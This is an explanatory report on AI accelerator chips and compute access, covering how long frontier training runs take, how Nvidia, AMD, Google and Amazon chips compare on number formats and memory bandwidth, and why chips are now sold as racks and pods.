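# Next-generation AI chips, shared hardware, and who can train frontier models

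## What does it take to train a frontier model, and what is compute access?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models use, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It does thousands of multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, are trained in data centres where tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators work on one job for weeks or months. Few organisations can assemble such a system, so the supply, price and design of these chips strongly affect which companies, universities and countries can build leading AI.

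Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is the number it can do each second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still the standard chip for comparisons, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ for the largest models.

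Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert a fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. By this measure OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went from about 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a non-profit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, and most public numbers on the subject come from it. A weakness of the unit is that peak speed leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 study with an index that counts speed, memory and links. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity alone.

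### Where the compute goes

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, chips repeatedly run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the chips adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. These two stages make up the final training run, which produces the released model. Before the final run, the developer runs experiments. It does small trial runs, tests new methods, generates artificial training data, and trains whole models that it never releases. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference.

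Experiments take most of the research budget. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI's compute spending was split in 2024, using press reports of documents the company had shown to investors. Inference cost about $1.8 billion, and training and research together cost about $5 billion, assuming OpenAI had spread its research bill over two years. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for that period's models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost roughly a tenth of the $5 billion, which is about 7% of the compute total. The split is approximate because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of the year.

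One company's spending in one year is weak evidence, so *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also examines MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, although OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to debug.

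Developers spend so much before the main training run because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and Epoch AI points out that finding out takes a lot of compute. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, similarly said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure of the method before committing to a long and costly pretraining run.

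If most of the spending goes to finding out what works, a follower that learns this from the leaders should be able to spend much less. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, so Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive.

A growing share of compute is also going to serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, whereas research had taken the larger share in 2024. Compute is only part of the cost of a model. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of a handful of large models, including GPT-4.

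### Arithmetic, memory and links

Training speed depends on how quickly a chip can move data as well as how quickly it can do arithmetic. At each step of the calculation, the chip fetches parameters and intermediate results from memory, does the arithmetic, and writes the results back. If the memory can't supply data fast enough, the arithmetic units sit idle. Manufacturers stack high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to speed up these transfers.

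Links between chips matter because a frontier model is far too big for one chip's memory. Engineers split the model across many chips, which have to pass partial results to one another at every step. They also run many copies of the model at the same time on different portions of the training text. The copies must combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step begins, so one slow connection can hold up the entire cluster.

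Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves, and slow memory and links reduce it. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links. Denain and Wu therefore assume a utilisation of only 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, which is below Epoch AI's usual figure. They assume at most 20% for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, and this inference uses the arithmetic units less fully.

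### How long a run takes

The length of a run follows from one division:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40%. The cluster does 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each second, so the run takes 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds. The table shows how many days the same run takes with other chip counts and utilisations.

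| H100s | 20% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 579 | 386 | 289 |
| 25,000 | 231 | 154 | 116 |
| 50,000 | 116 | 77 | 58 |
| 100,000 | 58 | 39 | 29 |
| 200,000 | 29 | 19 | 14 |

Halving utilisation slows training exactly as much as losing half the chips, so a developer with good engineers and 50,000 chips can keep up with a careless one that has 100,000. But chip count and utilisation are not really independent. Chips in a bigger cluster tend to spend more of their time exchanging data, so doubling the chips seldom halves the training time.

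Ten thousand chips could in theory complete the run, but it would take more than nine months even at 40%. Epoch AI puts the sensible limit at about nine months, because beyond that a developer does better to wait and start later with improved chips and methods. Frontier runs have still been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

Real runs don't follow the formula exactly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges, 70,000 chips for a little over four months, comes to nearly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed. But Epoch AI separately estimates the model's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twelfth of that. The second estimate may be too low, or the cluster may have spent much of those months on restarts and failed attempts, or running without all its chips installed. Either way, the 29-day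 figure assumes that everything goes well.

### How large frontier runs are

Developers used to publish enough about their models for outsiders to work out the training compute, but the leading ones have mostly stopped. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) reports that frontier developers no longer disclose even the number of parameters. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Stanford HAI (2026) lists compute among the major gaps. xAI, which did the two largest known training runs, scored 14, according to the trade site ComplexDiscovery.

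The figures below are outside estimates. All but the last come from a list Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025, with its own reliability grades. The last, for Grok 4, comes from Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which in September 2026 still described Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

| Model (developer) | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | low precision |
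| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | high precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | low precision |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | rests on vague company statements |

Epoch AI estimates training compute in three ways. It can calculate the total directly from the parameter count and the amount of training data, or use the division above if it has the number of chips and the length of the run. When it has neither pair of figures, it estimates compute from test scores, because models with more training compute tend to score higher. When Epoch AI checked this last method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, was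 more than four times too high. The Grok 4 figure depends on public remarks by xAI, and Epoch AI warns that it is significantly uncertain.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. More chips account for roughly 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. If compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run by November 2026 would have used around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. No published estimate is close to that. Secrecy may explain the gap, but so may a real slowdown, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

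GPT-5 also shows why "frontier model" needs two definitions. The term usually means one of the most capable models of the day. Epoch AI uses a stricter rule for its data, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. A developer can improve on its last model while using less training compute, so a model may meet the first definition but not the second.

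The chips for a much larger run exist. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. If the whole site worked on one job at 40% utilisation, it would finish the 10²⁶ run in two days and the 4 × 10²⁷ run in about eleven weeks.

### Four tests of compute access

Compute access is the ability to use enough chips, connected well enough, for long enough, at an affordable price. A developer must meet all four conditions at once, and many meet only some of them.

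The price of the run rules out MiniMax. The 29-day run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $100 million to $210 million at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research compute in the year to September 2025, so this run could have used the whole budget and left nothing for the experiments that normally take most of it.

The richest developers have the money for more chips but cannot get enough of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that the leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want to buy more chips than they can get. In April 2026 the largest data-centre operators were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand.

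Connection is the easiest test to overlook because a total in H100e doesn't show how the chips are linked. A developer that rents 100,000 H100s in fifty lots of 2,000, each in a different city, has as many chips as the cluster in the example, but ordinary long-distance links are far too slow for the constant exchange of data that a conventional training run needs. The developer could run a great many experiments on those chips, but not the training run in the example.

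Timing covers when the chips arrive and how long the developer can keep them. A 10²⁶ run would have been among the largest in the world at the start of 2025, and a developer whose chips came two years late would be training a model well behind the leaders. Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 2 and an older sister site. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that, according to the listing prospectus of SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. That is ample for a 29-day run but might be too short for one like GPT-4.5's.

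Whether a developer owns its chips is separate from all four tests. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories use chips that their parent companies own and must share them with the parents' other businesses. One building can mix these arrangements. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor as users alongside SpaceXAI. Owners can count on their chips for years but must pay for them upfront and absorb the loss in value when better ones come out. Renters avoid both burdens but have access only for as long as their contracts last.

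Some users neither own nor rent chips. A university or public programme may grant a researcher time on a shared machine, free or for a small fee. The grant usually covers a fixed number of hours on a modest number of chips, often after a wait, so grant holders tend to be limited by how much compute they get and when they get it, rather than by price.

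## What is changing inside AI chips?

Each new generation of accelerators does more arithmetic per second than the last, but the gain depends on the number format. On 16-bit numbers, the H100 reaches about 1 petaFLOPS (PFLOPS), or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, reaches 4. Nvidia advertises Rubin at 50 PFLOPS, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and is "sparse", meaning it counts multiplications that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero.

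Most of the difference between 4 and 50 comes from using shorter numbers. Chipmakers have also added more and faster memory, joined several pieces of silicon in one package and moved to newer manufacturing processes. These changes help some parts of training much more than others.

### Shorter numbers

Chips store numbers with fractional parts in a form similar to scientific notation, with some bits for the digits, others for a power of two that sets the size, and one for the sign. The most common 16-bit format in AI, bfloat16, has seven bits for the digits and eight for the power. An 8-bit format has less precision, less range or both. In the usual 4-bit layout, a number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Chips make 4-bit numbers usable by storing them in small blocks with a shared scaling factor, one for every 16 numbers in Nvidia's format and one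 for every 32 in AMD's. The largest possible value can then be 6 in one block and 0.006 in the next.

Engineers accept this because a short number needs a smaller multiplying circuit, so more circuits fit on the chip, and because it takes less memory and less time to move. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that Google's TPU 8t does matrix multiplication twice as fast in 4 bits as in 8.

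A trained model works well with low-precision numbers. Its parameters no longer change, so engineers can round them once, check the effect on the model's answers, and adjust. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes one method, GPTQ, that stores parameters in 3 or 4 bits each with minimal loss of accuracy and takes only a few GPU-hours for a model with 175 billion parameters. The intermediate results a model computes as it runs are harder to round. In models with more than about 6.7 billion parameters, a few of these results are around a hundred times larger than the rest, so crude rounding to 8 bits makes the model much worse.

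Training is harder still because of the gradients, the corrections that the chips calculate for each parameter. Gradients vary enormously in size. In a block of 4-bit numbers, anything smaller than a twenty-fourth of the largest value rounds to zero, so one large gradient can cause smaller ones in its block to be lost. The corrections are also tiny compared with the parameters they apply to. If a 4-bit parameter is 1.5 and the correction is 0.001, the parameter stays at 1.5, even after a thousand such corrections. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the parameters in a longer format and use short numbers only for the big multiplications. Even then, rounding errors in training affect every later step, whereas one in inference affects at most a single answer.

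Developers have made 8-bit training work at scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in training its V3 model, released in December 2024. Training in 4 bits has a much shorter track record.

### Six chips side by side

The table gives speeds for 8-bit numbers because all six chips support them and developers have trained large models with them. These are the peak speeds the makers claim.

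| Chip (maker) | 8-bit speed, PFLOPS | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Power, watts | Volume shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Nvidia) | 2 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | late 2022 |
| Blackwell, GB200 version (Nvidia) | 5 | 192 | 8 | 1,200 | around the end of 2024 |
| Trainium3 (Amazon) | 2.5 | 144 | 4.9 | not published | December 2025 |
| MI455X (AMD) | about 20 | 432 | 23.3 | over 2,000 (estimate) | July–September 2026 |
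| Rubin (Nvidia) | 17.5 | 288 | 19.2 | about 2,300 (unofficial) | August–October 2026 |
| TPU 8t (Google) | 6.3 | 216 | 6.5 | not published | not yet on general sale in November 2026 |

Two of the speeds are calculated from company claims. The TPU figure is half of the 12.6 PFLOPS that Google claims at 4-bit precision, and the MI455X figure is the 1.4 exaFLOPS (1,400 PFLOPS) that AMD claims for a rack, divided by its 72 chips. The power figures for the newest chips are uncertain. Tom's Hardware attributes the Rubin figure to an unofficial source, and ServeTheHome worked out the MI455X figure from the power draw of a whole rack because AMD had not disclosed one for the chip.

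A chip's launch can come long before it is available in quantity. Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026 and sent out samples in February, but its first quarter of production shipments ended on 25 October, with nearly $20 billion in Rubin revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that volume deliveries of the MI455X began in the third quarter. Google announced the TPU 8t in April, but it was still marked "coming soon" in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

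### Counting bits as well as operations

Bit-normalised performance is the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher merely by switching to shorter numbers. The H100 does 1 PFLOPS in 16 bits and 2 PFLOPS in 8 bits, so its bit-normalised performance is 16 in both cases.

| Chip | 16-bit speed, PFLOPS | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Bit-normalised, from 16-bit speed | Bit-normalised, from 8-bit speed |
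|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2 | none | 16 | 16 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 64 | 140 |

At launch, Nvidia claimed that Rubin was five times as fast as Blackwell for inference and 3.5 times as fast for training, Tom's Hardware reported. The inference claim compares Rubin's 50 PFLOPS with sparsity to Blackwell's 10 without it. The training claim is a fair comparison for a developer who trains in 8 or 4 bits. But Nvidia has given Rubin relatively few circuits for longer numbers, so a developer whose training code still runs in 16 bits gets only 1.6 times Blackwell's peak speed. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical commentary from the week after the launch, offers a similar guess of 1.5 to 2 times the speed of the latest Blackwell racks for most existing software.

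Google's figures have a similar problem. *Our eighth generation TPUs* lists 121 exaFLOPS for a full group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, nearly three times the previous generation. That figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which the previous chip, Ironwood, does not support natively. Google rated a group of 9,216 Ironwood chips at 42.5 exaFLOPS in 8 bits. Multiplying each figure by its number of bits gives 484 for TPU 8t and 340 for Ironwood, a gain of about 1.4 times.

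Bit-normalised performance can also understate a chip's useful speed. It counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, but if a model trained in 4 bits is just as good, each 4-bit operation has done as much useful work as a 16-bit one, and the chip's advertised 4-bit speed is the right measure. The dispute is therefore about how much of a frontier training run can move to 4 bits without making the model worse, and chipmakers' specifications can't settle that.

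### Memory and the memory wall

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds several dies (thin pieces of silicon) and has many short connections to the processor. The newest version, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as its predecessor. Total bandwidth is the number of stacks times the connections per stack times the speed of each connection. Rubin has eight stacks running at 9.375 gigabits per second per connection, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*, and 8 × 2,048 × 9.375 gigabits comes to 19.2 terabytes per second. AMD's MI455X has slower connections, at roughly 7.6 gigabits per second according to ServeTheHome, but its twelve stacks give it a higher total of 23.3 terabytes per second.

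Nvidia raised its memory bandwidth target for Vera Rubin from 13 TB/s in early 2025 to 22 TB/s at the start of 2026, then quietly lowered the published figure to 19.2 TB/s in September, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The HBM4 standard allows up to 2 TB/s per stack, or 16 TB/s for eight stacks, so even the lower figure means running the memory well above the standard. TechRadar adds that neither Nvidia's nor AMD's figures have been benchmarked.

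Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, and engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. The next table shows how many bytes the memory can deliver per thousand 8-bit operations at peak speed, and how much memory there is per PFLOPS.

| Chip | Bytes delivered per 1,000 operations | Memory per PFLOPS, GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 1.6 | 38 |
| Rubin | 1.1 | 16 |

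Blackwell nearly kept the H100's balance between memory and arithmetic, but Rubin did not. Rubin's 8-bit speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, while its memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high and its memory capacity 1.5 times. Rivals have similar ratios of bandwidth to 8-bit speed, with about 1.2 bytes per thousand operations for the MI455X and 1.0 for the TPU 8t. Trainium3 has 1.9, mostly because its arithmetic is slow by 2026 standards. For developers who stay with 16-bit numbers, Rubin's bandwidth has grown faster than its arithmetic speed, giving it 4.8 bytes per thousand operations compared with Blackwell's 3.2.

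Whether the lag hurts depends on how often a job reuses the data it fetches. Patel and Singh use a standard formula for this, the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

To run at its peak 8-bit speed, Rubin must do about 900 operations on every byte it fetches from memory, which is that speed divided by its memory bandwidth. The H100 and Blackwell need only about 600. Much of pretraining can reach Rubin's ratio because it multiplies very large tables and reuses each number many times. Generating text can't, because a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch every parameter the model uses, then multiply and add once with each. With 8-bit parameters that is two operations per byte, which would keep Rubin at about 0.2% of its peak speed.

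Operators get around this by generating hundreds of texts at once, so that each read of the parameters from memory serves all of them. But each text also needs its own cache of earlier results, which the chip rereads for every new token. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose parameters take up 140 GB in 16 bits, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache would reach 43 GB for a single text of 128,000 tokens. Four such caches take up more memory than the model, and adding more texts doesn't reduce the amount the chip must read for each one.

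Moving data also uses energy. Patel and Singh put the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the processor at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Those numbers come from an old manufacturing process, and reading HBM takes less energy than reading the ordinary memory they describe, but fetching a number still takes much more energy than multiplying it.

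Memory could lag further in the next generation. Nvidia had shown its planned Rubin Ultra chip with 1 TB of memory. With HBM in short supply, the company has reportedly tested versions with as little as 192 GB, less than Rubin has now, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*.

### Bigger packages, newer processes and more power

A lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, can print a die of at most about 860 square millimetres at once. The H100's processor was already close to that limit, so makers now put several dies in one package and join them so tightly that software can mostly treat them as one chip. Rubin has two dies with 336 billion transistors between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, while the H100 has 80 billion on one. AMD's MI455X uses more dies, stacking eight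 small compute dies on two larger ones that hold fast on-chip memory and the links between them, Tom's Hardware reports.

For training, the main benefit is that data moves much faster between dies in one package than between separate chips. A larger package also has a longer edge for memory stacks, which is how AMD fit twelve. Using several dies also lets a maker mix manufacturing processes. AMD makes the compute dies on the newest process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, and can use older, cheaper processes for the rest.

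A newer process packs more transistors into the same area and uses less energy for each operation. Blackwell shows how far packaging alone can go, since Nvidia made it on nearly the same process as the H100 and got most of its extra speed from a second die. Rubin moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and AMD's compute dies to the 2-nanometre one. (These names are labels for generations, and nothing on the chip is actually 2 nanometres wide.)

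Much of the extra speed has come from using more electricity. From the H100 to Rubin, peak 8-bit speed rose nearly ninefold. If the unofficial figure of 2,300 watts for Rubin is right, power rose 3.3-fold, so 8-bit operations per unit of energy rose about 2.7-fold. On the same assumption, 16-bit operations per unit of energy rose only about 1.2-fold, which is very little for two generations of chips.

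Power also limits how much of its peak speed a chip can sustain. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that peak speeds are extremely hard to reach because Nvidia's GPUs are power-limited. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre includes 40,000 Rubins, which leaves 2,500 watts for each chip and its share of the processors, networking and everything else on site. If a Rubin draws 2,300 watts at full speed, the chips in that data centre probably don't run at full speed, though Nvidia adds up their peak speeds as if they did.

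### Separate chips for training and for generating text

Pretraining needs arithmetic above all, while text generation needs memory bandwidth, so Google's eighth generation of TPUs has two chips. The TPU 8i has a fifth less peak speed than the TPU 8t, but it has a third more memory and bandwidth. It also has three times as much memory on the processor itself, so it can keep more of each text's cache there. Google had made inference chips before, and the *Lincoln AI Computing Survey* by Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) lists a TPU4i beside the TPU4. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the 8i as built for post-training as well as serving users, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists it as optimised for inference and reinforcement learning.

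That pairing makes sense because a model in reinforcement learning spends most of its time writing attempts at tasks, which is inference. If writing takes 80% of the time, chips that write twice as fast would shorten the run by 40%, while chips that adjust parameters twice as fast would shorten it by only 10%. Different chips can do the two jobs, because the ones that write attempts send back only text, which is very little data, and need a fresh copy of the parameters only from time to time. So a company that bought inference chips to serve its users can also use them for at least this stage of training.

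In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator for fast text generation that is separate from its main chip. It is based on the designs of Groq, whose technology Nvidia had licensed. Groq's chips keep a model's parameters in fast memory on the processor, which avoids most reading from HBM, but each chip holds so little that a large model needs a great many of them. Nvidia projects that adding LPX racks to Rubin racks will give up to 35 times more text per megawatt for models with a trillion parameters.

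The split between training and inference chips is only partial. Rubin does both jobs, and Google is also selling the TPU 8t's silicon in a system called TPU 8tx, for confidential inference and small-scale training. General-purpose chips have an advantage for a company whose needs change, because it can move them between serving users and pretraining, which it can't do with Groq units.

### Makers' claims against benchmarks

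MLPerf Training is the main shared benchmark for training speed. MLCommons, an industry consortium, chooses the models and sets a quality target for each, and entrants measure how long their machines take to reach it. Makers run the tests themselves and tune their software heavily for them, so MLPerf is only partly independent, but all entrants follow the same rules and can inspect each other's results.

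In the November 2025 round, Nvidia's GB300 systems, which use a later version of Blackwell, ran the Llama 3.1 405B pretraining test more than four times as fast as the same number of H100s, by Nvidia's count. The GB300's headline speed is about 7.5 times the H100's, at 15 PFLOPS in 4 bits against 2 in 8 bits. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits gives 60 against 16, a ratio of 3.8, which is much closer to the test result. Some of that agreement must be luck, because better memory, links and software also helped.

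Nvidia trained in 4 bits for that round and met the quality target, which is some evidence that gradients remain usable at such low precision. But the test starts from a partly trained model and stops when the model reaches the target, and Nvidia's largest entry, with more than 5,000 Blackwell chips, took only ten minutes. Rounding errors have far longer to build up in a frontier run that lasts for months.

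Outsiders have done more testing of inference. SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark called InferenceX, and Tom's Hardware reported its results for Google's Ironwood. In September 2026, Ironwood produced 50% more text per dollar than Nvidia's B200 on a large open-weight model, and 96% more than the newer B300. The test used 8-bit precision, so the B300 did not benefit from its higher 4-bit speed. In November, Ironwood, still at 8-bit precision, delivered 1.67 times the performance per dollar of a GB300 rack running at 4-bit precision.

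Nvidia's boldest training claim for Rubin, also a projection, is that it can train a model with 10 trillion parameters in a month using a quarter as many chips as the GB200 generation. Rubin's peak speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's in both 8-bit and 4-bit precision, so using a quarter as many chips would also require higher utilisation. It's hard to see how utilisation would rise when memory bandwidth has grown only 2.4-fold and the bandwidth of Nvidia's links between chips about 1.7-fold. One possible explanation is that a model of that size fits badly on the older racks, which have a third less memory.

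## Why are AI chips now sold as racks and pods?

Companies usually bought H100s in servers of eight. Nvidia's main Rubin product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack, or cabinet, of 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors. Google groups its TPU 8t chips in pods of up to 9,600. Chips in the same rack or pod can exchange data with each other much faster than with the rest of the data centre, and the largest models need chips to exchange a lot of data.

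### Scale-up and scale-out

A scale-up domain is a group of chips with links so fast that software can treat them almost as one chip. Nvidia calls its links NVLink. A scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins many domains into a cluster. Nvidia lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, so a GPU can exchange data nearly seven times as fast inside its rack as outside it. In June, Nvidia was still promising 3.6 TB/s and 0.4 TB/s, a ratio of nine. It has since cut the NVLink total for a rack from 260 to 216 TB/s, TechRadar reported.

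The slower network can connect many more chips over longer distances. Lambda, a cloud provider, lists clusters of up to 41,000 Rubin chips on InfiniBand and 128,000 on Ethernet. NVLink mostly runs over copper, which can carry signals this fast for only a metre or two. Optical cables reach further but cost more and use more power, so makers pack as many chips as they can into one cabinet. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, counts 5,000 copper cables in one NVL72 rack, totalling two miles.

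Schilling's *Für Vera Rubin* compares the link speeds of Nvidia's last three generations with those of AMD's Helios rack. The table combines those figures with the makers' memory sizes.

| System | Chips in one scale-up domain | High-bandwidth memory, TB | Link bandwidth per chip, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| Blackwell rack (GB200) | 72 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 | 3.0 |
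| AMD Helios rack | 72 | 31 | 3.6 |
| TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | about 2,000 | twice the previous TPU's |

Google's pod has 133 times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, but its chips are connected less directly. In the rack, any GPU can reach any other through a single layer of switches. In the pod, each chip connects only to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid are at most 16 steps apart. In a pod of 20 × 20 × 24 chips, the maximum would be 32 steps.

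The grid works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in much of pretraining, but it is slower when any chip may need to reach any other. Google therefore gave the TPU 8i, its chip for generating text, a different layout in which data takes at most seven steps between any two of 1,024 chips. A chip in a TPU 8t pod takes longer to reach memory on distant chips than on nearby ones, although Google describes the pod's memory as a single pool.

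Nvidia uses the word "pod" for a group of racks. Its SuperPOD has eight racks with 576 GPUs in total, and it also markets a 40-rack "POD" that includes other equipment. The server maker Supermicro sells a 16-rack unit with 1,152 Rubin GPUs and 331 TB of memory, according to Asianet Newsable. In all of these, NVLink connects GPUs only within a rack, so the scale-up domain is still 72 GPUs.

### Fitting the model

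A model with one trillion parameters takes up 1 TB if each parameter is stored as an 8-bit (one-byte) number. An H100 server has eight chips with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total, so the parameters alone would need two servers. A Rubin rack has enough memory to hold about 20 copies of them.

Training needs much more memory than this. Developers usually keep a master copy of each parameter as a 32-bit number, plus two 32-bit running averages of its past corrections. That comes to 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for the trillion-parameter model, before counting any intermediate results. It would fill 19 H100 servers but only about 60% of a Rubin rack. A model with ten trillion parameters would need 120 TB, or six Rubin racks. Developers can move some of this data into the ordinary memory attached to the rack's other processors, but access is slower there.

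The traffic between chips is a stronger reason to buy a rack than memory is. A server with eight Rubins has 2.3 TB of memory, more than twice what the trillion parameters take up at 8 bits, and developers can add servers if they need more.

### Traffic in a mixture-of-experts model

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model have many parameters but use only some of them per token. Mixtral 8×7B, an open-weight model, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion per token, according to Patel and Singh. All the experts must still stay in memory, because the next token may need any of them.

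Engineers spread the experts of a layer over many chips. When a token reaches the layer, the chip handling it sends the token's intermediate result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Those chips send back their answers, the first chip adds them together, and the exchange repeats at the next layer. In training, the exchanges happen again in reverse, when the chips work out the corrections.

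To estimate how much data this is, consider a model with 60 layers, eight experts per token, 8,000 numbers in each intermediate result and 40 billion parameters in use at a time, roughly the proportions of DeepSeek's V3.

- At 16 bits per number, an intermediate result is 16 kilobytes. Eight go out and eight come back, so each layer moves 256 kilobytes per token.
- Sixty layers, forwards and in reverse, move about 31 megabytes per token.
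- Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, or 240 billion. A Rubin running at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed would get through about 29,000 tokens a second.
- Each chip must therefore send about 0.9 TB/s and receive as much.

NVLink's 3 TB/s counts both directions, so a Rubin can send 1.5 TB/s inside the rack, which is enough to train at full speed. It can send only about 0.225 TB/s over the scale-out network. If all the traffic left the rack, training would run at a quarter of the speed, wasting three-quarters of the money spent on arithmetic capacity.

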